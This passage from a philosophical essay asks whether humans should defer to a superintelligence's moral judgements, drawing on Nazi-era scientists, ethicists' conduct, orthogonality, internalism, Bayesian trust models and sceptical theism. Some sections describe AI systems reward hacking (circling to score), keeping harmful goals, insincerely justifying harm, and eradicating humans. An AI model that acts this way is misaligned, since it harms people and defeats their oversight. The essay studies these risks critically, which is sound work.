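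Dung, who rejects Aaronson's conclusion, accepts much of this history and adds that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria. But many of them were Jewish, and the regime had dismissed them or was about to. Their leaving is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because people of any intelligence would object to a government that wanted to get rid of them. Scientists who could have prospered under the Nazis are a better test, and their record is mixed. Jordan joined the party, and Heisenberg accommodated the regime without joining. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who led the campaign against Einstein's physics, had both won Nobel Prizes.

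Aaronson's readers raised other difficulties. Noah pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, on behalf of a dictator who had purged intellectuals on a vast scale. Tom Bouely mentioned Fritz Haber, the chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon in the First World War, and the German engineers whose rockets were built by concentration camp prisoners. Aaronson answered that the Allies had better scientists, but he also narrowed his claim. In his experience, kindliness has nothing to do with intelligence or education. He thinks intelligence and education do correlate with an ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations, though neither is necessary or sufficient for it. This narrower claim is more plausible than the one about the war, and it is relevant to a superintelligence, which would face plenty of unfamiliar situations but might still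 be unkind.

In *Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020), Schwitzgebel used a complete list of German philosophy professors to find 179 who had qualified for a professorship by 1932. Of these, 58, or 32 per cent, joined the Nazi Party or one of its paramilitary organisations, compared with an estimated 21 to 25 per cent of German professors as a whole. Excluding the 22 philosophers whom the Nazis classed as Jewish, and so barred from joining, raises the figure to 37 per cent. About a third of the non-Jewish philosophers neither joined nor suffered a severe penalty, which suggests that a philosopher could usually keep his post without joining.

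Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers were not especially less likely than other professors to support Nazism. He does not conclude that they were keener on it, because the pressure may have varied between subjects. Philosophers may even have been more common among those who resisted, since the regime dismissed, imprisoned or otherwise severely punished 30 per cent of the non-Jewish ones, some for their politics and some for their family connections, but nobody seems to have comparable figures for other subjects.

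Aaronson could reply that these were the mediocrities he had in mind, but he would then need a way to rank them without considering their politics. Many philosophers consider Martin Heidegger, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, one of the most important thinkers of the twentieth century. Aaronson says Heidegger is exactly the sort of "philosopher" he would have expected to become a Nazi. He may be right about Heidegger's philosophy, but the claim that first-rate minds rejected Nazism is hard to test if supporting Nazism makes people doubt that someone had a first-rate mind.

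The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of the Nazi defendants at Nuremberg a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue intelligence test, on which the average score is 100. Their average was about 128. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, scored 143. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the Netherlands when Heisenberg lectured there, scored 141, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest score, 106.

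These scores show that a very intelligent person can do appalling things, but they are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence makes this more or less likely. People of low intelligence seldom get to run ministries, so the defendants would probably have scored well whatever the general connection between intelligence and morality. Gilbert also had no matching group of officials who had refused to serve. The test adjusted for age, which raised the scores of older men like Schacht. The court acquitted Schacht and sentenced Göring, Seyss-Inquart and Streicher to death.

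### Do experts in ethics behave better?

Perhaps skill at moral reasoning matters more for good conduct than general intelligence does, and a superintelligence would presumably have that skill too. Professors of ethics practise moral reasoning for a living, so their conduct is a reasonable place to look for its effects.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, review 18 measures of how ethicists behave, most of which compare them with other philosophers. The researchers looked up voting records, counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences, and sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other fields 58 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance. Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference. Ethicists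 did worse on one measure, because relatively obscure ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries (8.5 per cent against 5.7), though this doesn't establish who took them.

The separate studies could have missed small differences, so Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures. Ethicists broke the norm in question in 20.8 per cent of about 8,500 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent of about 9,600. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them.

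Survey results on eating meat show how much moral opinions can differ from behaviour. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, as did 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy and 33 per cent of the other philosophers, who disapproved of meat less than the ethicists did.

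When researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better on the vast majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and also reported eating less meat. Moral reflection may sometimes change what people do, or people who already avoid meat may be drawn to ethics.

Most of this evidence concerns minor matters, and some of it relies on what the professors said about themselves. People disagree about some of the norms, such as whether philosophers should pay dues to a professional association. Schwitzgebel and Rust allow that ethicists might be better in ways nobody measured, such as how gently they speak to their children. Both groups were highly educated, so the studies can't show whether cleverer people behave better than less clever ones. But they cast doubt on the claim that greater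 skill at moral reasoning reliably leads to better conduct, which a defender of a superintelligence would need to establish.

### Could an intelligent machine keep a bad goal?

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal the agent pursues for its own sake). This is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom's superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, and turns even people into them, might therefore be possible but very rare. Aaronson accepts that one could exist, but thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much. If he is correct, a superintelligence's choices could be evidence of what is right even if the thesis is true.

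According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of the world and learning to respond to other features depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, most superintelligences would have some moral sensitivity, because engineers could not easily remove it without damaging the rest of the machine's intelligence.

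Dung replies that a machine might be excellent at moral reasoning, and even write the best ethics papers, without wanting to do what the papers recommend. This is a good reply if Railton's "responsive" means only that the machine recognises the features. But Railton may mean that the machine is also moved by them, in which case Dung has to show that a mind that learns as Railton describes could recognise the features without being moved by them. The evidence about psychopaths doesn't settle this, because human children learn facts and values together from the people who bring them up, and a machine might not.

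Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that a superintelligence could escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about ethics. But when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon imagine a machine that wants to win at Go and works out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think of this couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or question whether winning at Go is worth so much.

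Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could certainly consider these things. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal is better than its own, and its only standard is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to, say, preserving ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. It usually wouldn't, so the machine keeps its goal. Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a reason not to let that wish change, because he might then join the other side.

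There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy the first one, along with every paperclip it finds, unless the first machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The first machine would agree, because giving up its paperclip goal would leave more paperclips in existence than refusing.

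The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

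People seem to change what they care about most, sometimes after thinking about it. Dung suggests that the human equivalents of a machine's final goal might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. That seems doubtful, since hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. He also suggests, more plausibly, that a machine's goals might come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if human goals don't. In that case, people's ability to reconsider their goals would be weak evidence of what a machine with the same ability would do.

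### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Another argument is that moral knowledge leads to good conduct. Dung takes it from earlier work by Häggström, who doubts that its premises are all true.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and it is possible to know which.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
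4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

The third premise is a strong form of moral internalism. Philosophers who reject it, called externalists, think a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and feel no inclination to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the combination of realism and internalism that the argument requires is probably less popular than one would expect from these figures.

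The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist. Such a person might be a professor of ethics who gives students excellent advice about honesty but steals from the fund for students in hardship. He says stealing from it is wrong but feels nothing. An externalist will say he knows it is wrong and doesn't care. A strong internalist has to deny that he sincerely judges it wrong. She would say he either uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong or doesn't fully grasp what it means.

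The externalist and the internalist can agree that men like this professor exist and that the money has gone, but they disagree about whether he is making a moral judgement. Dung uses this to answer the argument. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

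A defender of the argument could say that a superintelligence, by definition, knows the moral truths and so makes sincere judgements about them. If strong internalism is true, nobody makes such judgements without being motivated to act on them, so this definition requires a superintelligence to have good motives. A machine without those motives would not meet the definition, but it could still outdo humans at physics, strategy and predicting what ethicists will say, and it would be just as dangerous.

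The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because a motive can lose to a stronger one. The surgeon who drinks at lunch may be reluctant to operate afterwards but do it anyway. Many internalists hold an even weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Häggström says the argument guarantees good conduct only if a stronger form of internalism is true, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent must act on what it knows. He calls the argument's combined assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they all hold but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility should lower our estimate of the danger from a superintelligence, though not to zero.

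### Does reflection always end in the same place?

Even an agent that freely revises its goals might not revise them towards anything good. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on Aaronson's post. He wrote that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and, in recent times, much of their culture. A paperclip maximiser might also reflect on itself. But Yudkowsky thinks that reflection could settle at any of several stable end points, and that a machine that starts somewhere very different from humans need not reach one that is friendly to them.

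Let *R*(*g*) be the goal an agent has after it reflects on its present goal *g*. A goal is a fixed point if reflection leaves it unchanged, so that *R*(*g*) = *g*. If there is only one fixed point and every path leads to it, all agents that reflect for long enough will end up with the same goal. If there are several, agents that reflect in the same way can end up with different goals, depending on where they start.

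Häggström describes a similar picture, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. Under the orthogonality thesis, nearly any goal is a possible end point for an agent, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order there is only one. The number could also lie in between, or an agent's goals might never settle. Nobody knows which of these is right. Thoughtful people still disagree about morality after long reflection, which is some reason to suspect several end points, though perhaps none of these people has reflected for long enough.

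Aaronson conceded to Yudkowsky that all his evidence came from humans, and explained that his claim was about the minds people are likely to build. He expected future machines to resemble GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". If so, their starting points might be fairly close to ours, because they would learn from human writing. Aaronson told another reader that his analogies were uncertain and only lowered his estimate of the danger.

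Dung thinks current AI training methods are evidence against the idea that greater intelligence makes good conduct more likely. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can train systems to be very good at collecting almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems that play video games have learned to score by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on a pointless reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have.

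More capable AI models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. But in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and say that a capable model without it does not show the same agreement. A critic estimating how often a machine is likely to act wrongly will learn more from how its makers trained and tested it than from how intelligent it is.

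### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect clever machines to be good. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 participants in Britain. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each started with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Myers and Everett told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were.

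The participants still thought that greater intelligence would make both the AI and Tom more concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The effect was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56). They expected an even bigger improvement in moral understanding, which is easier to defend. They also trusted the more intelligent AI more, but did not trust the more intelligent Tom significantly more. When participants in another study were asked directly what the gain in intelligence would change, they expected the agent to become more trustworthy and also more dangerous.

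These ratings are of imaginary agents, so they are evidence of what people believe about intelligent machines, not of how such machines behave. Some participants may have assumed that anyone who built such a powerful AI would have made it safe. Myers and Everett call the belief a "moral illusion" of intelligence, which goes a little further than their data, since it is not an illusion if Aaronson is right. But people who hold it without knowing anything about a machine's goals are like the critic who assumes that only one act in a hundred is wrong. They will tend to distrust their own condemnation of the valley's flooding, even if it is sound.

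Participants also inferred intelligence from morality. When they read that Tom was very immoral, they rated him as particularly unintelligent, more so than an equally immoral AI. People may make a similar inference when they look back at the professors who supported Hitler and decide that they were never very good scholars.

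## Testing the defence that the agent knew better

A defender of a far more intelligent agent can accept that it is subject to human moral standards and still dismiss its human critics. The defender can argue that the agent understands those standards better than the critics do, so when they condemn something it did, they are probably wrong. This defence would be strongest if the agent never made mistakes, the case Aaronson and his reader hnau argued about.

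### A mind that understands everything

hnau had brought in the all-understanding intelligence to make Aaronson less hopeful about machines. The truths of physics are cold, hnau wrote, and evolution and capitalism are ruthless, so a mind that saw everything clearly and needed nothing from people was unlikely to share the values of any "bag of meat". Aaronson then made this mind the judge of whether he should exist.

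hnau refused to accept its verdict, hoping not to "go gentle" even on learning that there was no reason to exist. Aaronson called this a sleight of hand. Perhaps nobody has an ultimate reason to exist, he wrote, but nobody has a reason not to exist either, and a superintelligence could easily believe both. He had asked about a mind that concludes he positively should not exist. He was right that these are different conclusions. A village may have no need of a second bakery, but that doesn't mean someone ought to burn it down.

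Aaronson's argument is short:

1. The intelligence understands everything, including who ought to exist.
2. It concludes that Aaronson ought not to exist.
3. So Aaronson ought not to exist.

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But someone who is sure that Aaronson may go on existing, and who hears the intelligence conclude otherwise, can infer that it does not understand everything. Aaronson saw this and objected that it contradicted the assumption. That objection is fair inside a thought experiment, because whoever invents the intelligence decides what it understands. In real life, people would meet a machine that had been right about, say, protein folding and the weather, and that then announced that Aaronson ought not to exist. They could either believe the announcement or stop believing that the machine understood everything. The thought experiment rules out the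 second option by assumption, which is why the puzzle seems to have no way out.

The first premise also assumes that there are moral truths to understand. If the universe is as bleak as hnau suggested, a mind could understand all of it without learning that anyone ought or ought not to exist. But Aaronson describes himself in the same post as "just enough of a moral realist" to believe that a machine in pursuit of wisdom would not harvest the iron from human blood. On his view, a machine that wanted him gone would probably lack wisdom.

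### How far to trust a better judge

The philosopher Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, worked out what it would mean to trust someone's judgement completely. You treat an advisor as an expert if you adopt her probabilities, whatever they turn out to be. For any claim *H*, and any set of probabilities *P′* that she might hold, your own probability *P* obeys

*P*(*H* | the advisor has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*)

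If you defer to a weather forecaster and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, so do you. When you know something she doesn't, you should adopt the probability she would have if you told her. In Elga's example, a man has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster doesn't know.

Aaronson's intelligence would be an expert about everything, and nobody could tell it anything new. But Elga thinks it is hardly ever reasonable for people to trust anyone as much as they would trust such an expert. If his weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect advisor does not deserve absolute trust, because people should not be certain that they can identify good advisors. Someone who met a mind that understood everything would still be relying on her own fallible judgement that it did.

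Elga offers a rule for more ordinary advisors. When you and an advisor disagree, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before working through the question, supposing that a disagreement like this would arise. That confidence is 50 per cent if you consider the advisor exactly as good a judge as you are, and lower if you consider her a better one.

Under this rule, a critic who has good reason to trust a superior agent's moral judgement can't discard that reason simply because the agent now disagrees with her. Elga imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them always assumed that she was probably right, she would end up convinced that she was a much better judge than her friend, with no evidence except their disagreements.

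A human critic can take into account how outrageous the agent's verdict seems. Suppose two friends are splitting the bill for a modest dinner. One calculates that each of them owes $28, and the other gets $280. The first can trust her own answer, even if she thinks they are equally good at arithmetic, because people whose answers look insane have usually made a mistake. She may lose this advantage if her friend finds $28 just as insane. A superior agent might well find human moral opinions as absurd as humans find its own, so the critic's horror counts for most if she has tended to be right in past disputes that appalled both sides.

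Moral disputes bring a further difficulty. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. To assess Beth's judgement on that question, Ann would look at Beth's opinions on related ones, such as whether humans have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too, so Ann doesn't regard her as an equal on abortion, however clever Beth is. A human critic could say the same of a superintelligence that disagreed with her about suffering, promises and property.

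That is reasonable but uncomfortable, because a slaveholder in 1780 could have dismissed an abolitionist in the same way. The two would have disagreed about a great deal besides slavery. Elga's rule covers how people should use their rating of an advisor, but he acknowledges that he has no general account of how they should arrive at it. With a superior agent, most of the difficulty is in deciding on that rating.

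### Taking a moral view on trust

Even if the critic rates the agent as a better moral judge than herself, many philosophers think it would be odd for her to adopt its view without seeing the reasons. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) imagines someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat, asks a friend, and does whatever the friend says. Nobody minds if he trusts her about whether animals can suffer, but it seems important that he make up his own mind on the moral question.

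Sarah McGrath, in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and later work, challenges moral realists to explain why, if there are moral facts, people shouldn't defer to experts about them as they do about other facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that other people are usually our equals as moral judges, and deferring to an equal looks suspicious on any subject. If this is the whole explanation, it gives humans no reason to refuse to defer to a superior agent, because the agent isn't their equal.

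Hills's explanation would still apply. She distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the answer in similar cases. People mostly acquire these abilities through practice. A critic who took a superintelligence's word that it could rightly flood one valley might be correct about that valley but unable to judge the next. Hills also adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper who gives the right change. If he does so only because someone told him it was right, she thinks his act is right but lacks moral worth, because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

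Hills also reports Robert Howell's worry that a moral belief taken on trust may not connect with the believer's feelings or other beliefs. A man who accepted on a machine's authority that he ought not to exist would presumably still try to stay alive. This may be why Aaronson added that he should at least "want to want" nonexistence.

These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that the critic should ignore the agent. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields at best knowledge, not understanding, but points out that something can be less than ideal without being bad. Hills accepts that some people ought to defer. One of her cases, from Karen Jones, is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is poor at spotting it, so he would do well to believe the women who point it out. Perhaps everyone is in Peter's position next to a much better moral judge. Peter could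 sometimes see the point once somebody explained it, so a critic in his position should ask the agent for its reasons as well as its verdict.

### When the agent's motives are uncertain

We have so far assumed that the agent is at least trying to do what is right. Great intelligence is weak evidence of that, so a critic has to allow that the agent may not be trying.

Suppose a superintelligence empties the savings account of a retired bus driver. His neighbour was 99 per cent sure beforehand that this would be wrong. She thinks a well-motivated agent of this ability would take the money 1 per cent of the time if taking it were wrong, and 99 per cent of the time if it were permissible. A badly motivated agent would take it half the time either way, because it doesn't care whether taking it is wrong. She also thinks the agent's motives are independent of whether taking the money is wrong, so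 learning about one wouldn't change her view of the other.

Let *g* be the chance she gave, before the act, to the agent's having good motives. Then the chance that it takes the money is

*a* = 0.01*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) if taking it is wrong

*b* = 0.99*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) if taking it is permissible

Once the money has gone, Bayes' rule gives her new confidence that the act was wrong:

0.99*a* / (0.99*a* + 0.01*b*)

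If she is certain of the agent's good motives, *g* is 1, so *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.99. Her confidence falls to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099), or 50 per cent, because the agent's reliability, at odds of 99 to 1, cancels out her initial odds of 99 to 1.

If she thought good motives were 90 per cent likely, *a* is 0.059 and *b* is 0.941. Her confidence that the agent did wrong becomes 0.0584 / (0.0584 + 0.0094), or about 86 per cent. If she thought they were 50 per cent likely, *a* is 0.255 and *b* is 0.745, and her confidence remains about 97 per cent.

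The act is also evidence about the agent's motives. Beforehand, she would have expected a well-motivated agent to take the money only about 2 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198), and a badly motivated one to take it 50 per cent of the time. If she initially thought good and bad motives equally likely, the chance that the agent's motives are good is now 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.5), or about 4 per cent.

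| Chance of good motives before the act | Confidence afterwards that the act was wrong | Chance of good motives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% | 26% |
| 50% | 97% | 4% |

Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post about imaginary aliens, contains half of this reasoning. It argues that an advanced and moral Gorgon civilisation would not experiment on a moral species such as humans. If so, people who woke up in a Gorgon laboratory should doubt the Gorgons' morals before they doubt their own objections.

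The figures also affect blame. If the neighbour is certain that the agent meant well, she has good reason to excuse even a wrong act as a rare and honest mistake. If she thinks there is only a 4 per cent chance that it meant well, she has little reason to excuse the act.

### What drives the result

Greater intelligence would hardly change these figures, and so would do very little for the defence, unless the neighbour were already sure of the agent's motives. Suppose a well-motivated agent never made a moral mistake, and took the money whenever that was permissible and never when it was wrong. If the neighbour is certain that its motives are good, her confidence that it did wrong drops to zero, and she faces Aaronson's puzzle. If she thinks good motives are 90 per cent likely, her confidence falls to 84 per cent instead of 86. If she thinks they are 50 per cent likely, it stays at about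 97 per cent.

The assumption that a badly motivated agent would take the money half the time matters more. A superintelligence might have no use for a bus driver's savings, so even a badly motivated one might take them only 1 per cent of the time. In that case, if the neighbour initially thought good and bad motives equally likely, her confidence that its motives were bad would fall to about 66 per cent. If even badly motivated agents would rarely commit a theft, it is more likely to have some other explanation. So the defence works better for acts that bring the agent no obvious benefit, and badly for those that bring it money or power.

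Another assumption is that a good agent would take the driver's savings 99 per cent of the time when this was permissible. That favours the agent, and it is odd, because well-motivated people leave most permissible things undone. If a good agent would take the savings only 10 per cent of the time when this was permissible, the neighbour would still be about 91 per cent sure that the act was wrong, even if she had no doubt about the agent's motives.

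The neighbour's own 99 per cent may be too high. Elga's rule lets her take into account how sure she feels, but only as far as she already had reason to expect convictions that strong to be right. If they are right only nine times in ten, she should start at 90 per cent, and with even odds that the agent's motives are bad, she would end at about 75 per cent. Her reliability may also not be independent of the agent's motives: if the agent had taught her most of what she believes about right and wrong, bad motives would make it more likely that her opinion of the theft was mistaken.

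The agent may defend itself by saying that the act was permissible, so the neighbour needs to know whether it is sincere. Suppose she hears it say this before she knows whether it took the money. A well-motivated agent would say so 1 per cent of the time if the act were wrong and 99 per cent of the time if it were permissible, but a badly motivated one would always say so. If she thinks good and bad motives are equally likely, hearing the defence only lowers her confidence that the act would be wrong from 99 per cent to about 98.

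Finally, the question has to be one that intelligence helps to answer. Whether to ban a pesticide depends on crop yields, insects and hospital admissions, and a superintelligence could predict all of these far better than people can. But when the question is whether a man's slowness at arithmetic makes it permissible to take his savings, it is not clear what a superintelligence would notice that the neighbour hasn't. Suppose that even a well-motivated agent would take the money 20 per cent of the time if that were wrong and 80 per cent of the time if it were permissible. If the agent took the money, the neighbour could be certain of its good motives and still be 96 per cent sure that it had made a mistake.

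Someone who says that the agent knew better therefore has to show that it is sincere and has good motives, and explain how its intelligence is relevant to the question in dispute. Aaronson's stipulation concerned only what the intelligence knows, so it does not establish that the agent is sincere or has good motives.

### Being right and being in charge

Even if the neighbour came to believe that the act was right, the driver would not necessarily have to hand over his savings. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by commanding them. Estlund calls the view that expertise confers this power the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's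 consent.

Estlund asks us to suppose that one religion is true. If knowledge gave people a right to rule, that religion's followers could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted them. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were correct. A superintelligence could easily be that powerful. Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, a range that excludes the crazy and the vicious.

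The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan is right that numbers alone prove little, and Estlund agrees. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than tossing a coin.

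*Authority and Expertise* also denies that experts should rule, but without relying on a test of general acceptability. It argues that an expert has authority over people only if obeying makes up for some shortcoming of theirs, such as unreliable judgement, without leaving them with much the same problem. A man who is a bad judge of character can't solve this problem by obeying whoever seems wisest to him. Similarly, people who are poor judges of right and wrong may also be poor judges of which machine to obey.

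Knowing better sometimes justifies force. In John Stuart Mill's example, a bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. But the man doesn't want to fall into the river, so the bystander is helping him do what he wants. The bus driver, by contrast, wants to keep his money, and Aaronson presumably wants to stay alive.

People can also have a duty to comply with a decision that they rightly believe is mistaken. Estlund's example is a tax law that charges someone more than is just, but that a properly working democracy passed after hearing the taxpayer's objections. Estlund thinks the law still binds the taxpayer, within limits. Whether to believe an agent's verdict is a separate question from whether to submit to it, and someone can consistently do either without the other.

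Dung remarks that humans arguably should not resist if their extinction really were the morally best outcome. This is harder to answer, because the humans in his example would be obstructing a right act, not just disobeying an order. But it is not obvious that victims must always stand aside for a justified act. Suppose a pilot is justified in bombing a weapons factory, although the bombs will also hit the house next door. The family in the house has done nothing wrong, and many people would hesitate to call it wrong for them to shoot the plane down if they can.

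hnau's refusal makes most sense as an answer to this question about resistance. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends. Aliens who are smarter and better than humans conclude that the universe would be better off without them. Williams thought that people who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their own species, much as an ethnic or cultural group might resist another that wanted to absorb it. Julian Savulescu objects that this is a prejudice like racism. Grau replies that concern for human beings as such is, for many people, at least as basic as any value that someone might use to justify or criticise it.

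Not everyone feels this loyalty. One of Aaronson's readers quoted Yudkowsky's 1998 warning, published long before he became known for his fear of superintelligence, that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." Aaronson wrote that he did not yet know whose side he would be on, and would at least like to hear the alien's side of the story. For those who do feel it, loyalty may be a good enough reason to fight, but it is not evidence that the aliens are mistaken. A mother who hides her son from the police may be acting from a loyalty that most people respect, but her loyalty doesn't show that he is innocent.

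## Judging when the agent's reasons may be beyond human understanding

Heisenberg's case is little help in judging an agent whose reasons may be beyond human understanding, because people can understand his. When he was invited to stay with Hans Frank in Kraków, he could go, decline or plead illness, and nobody defends his decision to go by saying that he had a reason no human mind could grasp. His aims, such as saving German physics and keeping out of a camp, are easy to understand, and so are his excuses. Outsiders could follow even the dispute about the critical mass once physicists had explained it. His critics often lacked facts, but they never had to wonder whether he had a justification they were incapable of understanding.

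People who don't understand what a superintelligence is doing, or why, can wrongly condemn it or wrongly approve of it. Two stories by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrate these mistakes. His *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants, in order to explore how people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligence. In one story, the humans notice a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony. The ants have no concept of infection, so if they could form an opinion, they would probably think the humans were kidnapping their nestmates. In the other, the humans enjoy saving ants from anteaters so much that they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. Ants who saw only the spearing would think the humans were heroes.

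The longest debate about judging an agent with hidden reasons concerns God.

### Job and the fawn

God's answer to Job appeals to Job's ignorance at least as much as to God's power, which Hobbes took to be its basis. Job has lost his livestock, his ten children and his health, and his friends assume that God is punishing him. He demands an explanation, but after God questions him about the making of the earth, he admits that he spoke of things he didn't understand.

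Job never learns that God let Satan torment him to find out whether his piety would survive the loss of his good fortune. Readers do know this hidden reason, but many think it a poor one, especially for letting Job's children die. God also rebukes Job's friends, who had made up a justification for what God did, and says that Job spoke rightly about him.

The modern debate often starts from a fawn. In a 1979 paper, the philosopher William Rowe imagined lightning starting a forest fire that horribly burns a fawn, which lies in agony for several days before it dies. The fawn hasn't misused its free will, and the suffering does nothing for its character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out Rowe's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

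1. Some intense suffering is such that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent all such suffering if it could.
3. So no all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being exists.

Most of the debate has been about the first premise. Rowe considered the goods he knew of, including ones people can only partly imagine, such as eternal bliss. He thought none of them would justify letting the fawn suffer, and inferred that probably nothing would. A critic of a superintelligence reasons the same way when she can think of nothing that would justify flooding an inhabited valley and infers that probably nothing would.

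### When failing to see a reason counts

In 1984 the philosopher Stephen Wykstra proposed that, roughly, failing to see something supports the belief that it isn't there only if it is reasonable to think that we would probably see it if it were. For example, someone who looks down from the twentieth floor and sees no caterpillars on the flowers below has little reason to conclude that there are none. Wykstra compared humans looking for God's reasons to a one-month-old baby looking for its parents' reasons for letting something hurt it.

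Wykstra's rule led to sceptical theism, the view that human failure to see a good reason for an evil (any serious suffering or wrong) is weak evidence that God has no such reason. An atheist can accept this too, since it is a claim about how strong the evidence is.

It helps to put numbers on the rule. Let *u* be a critic's confidence, before she looks for a justification, that none exists. Let *d* be the chance that she would detect one if it did exist, and assume that she never thinks she has found one when there is none. If she looks and finds nothing, her confidence that no justification exists becomes

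*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*))

A person who finds no justification for the agent's action can calculate the probability that none exists. If she starts at even odds and would detect an existing justification 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If she would detect one only 5 per cent of the time, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or about 51 per cent.

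| Chance of detecting a justification | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% | Confidence afterwards, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
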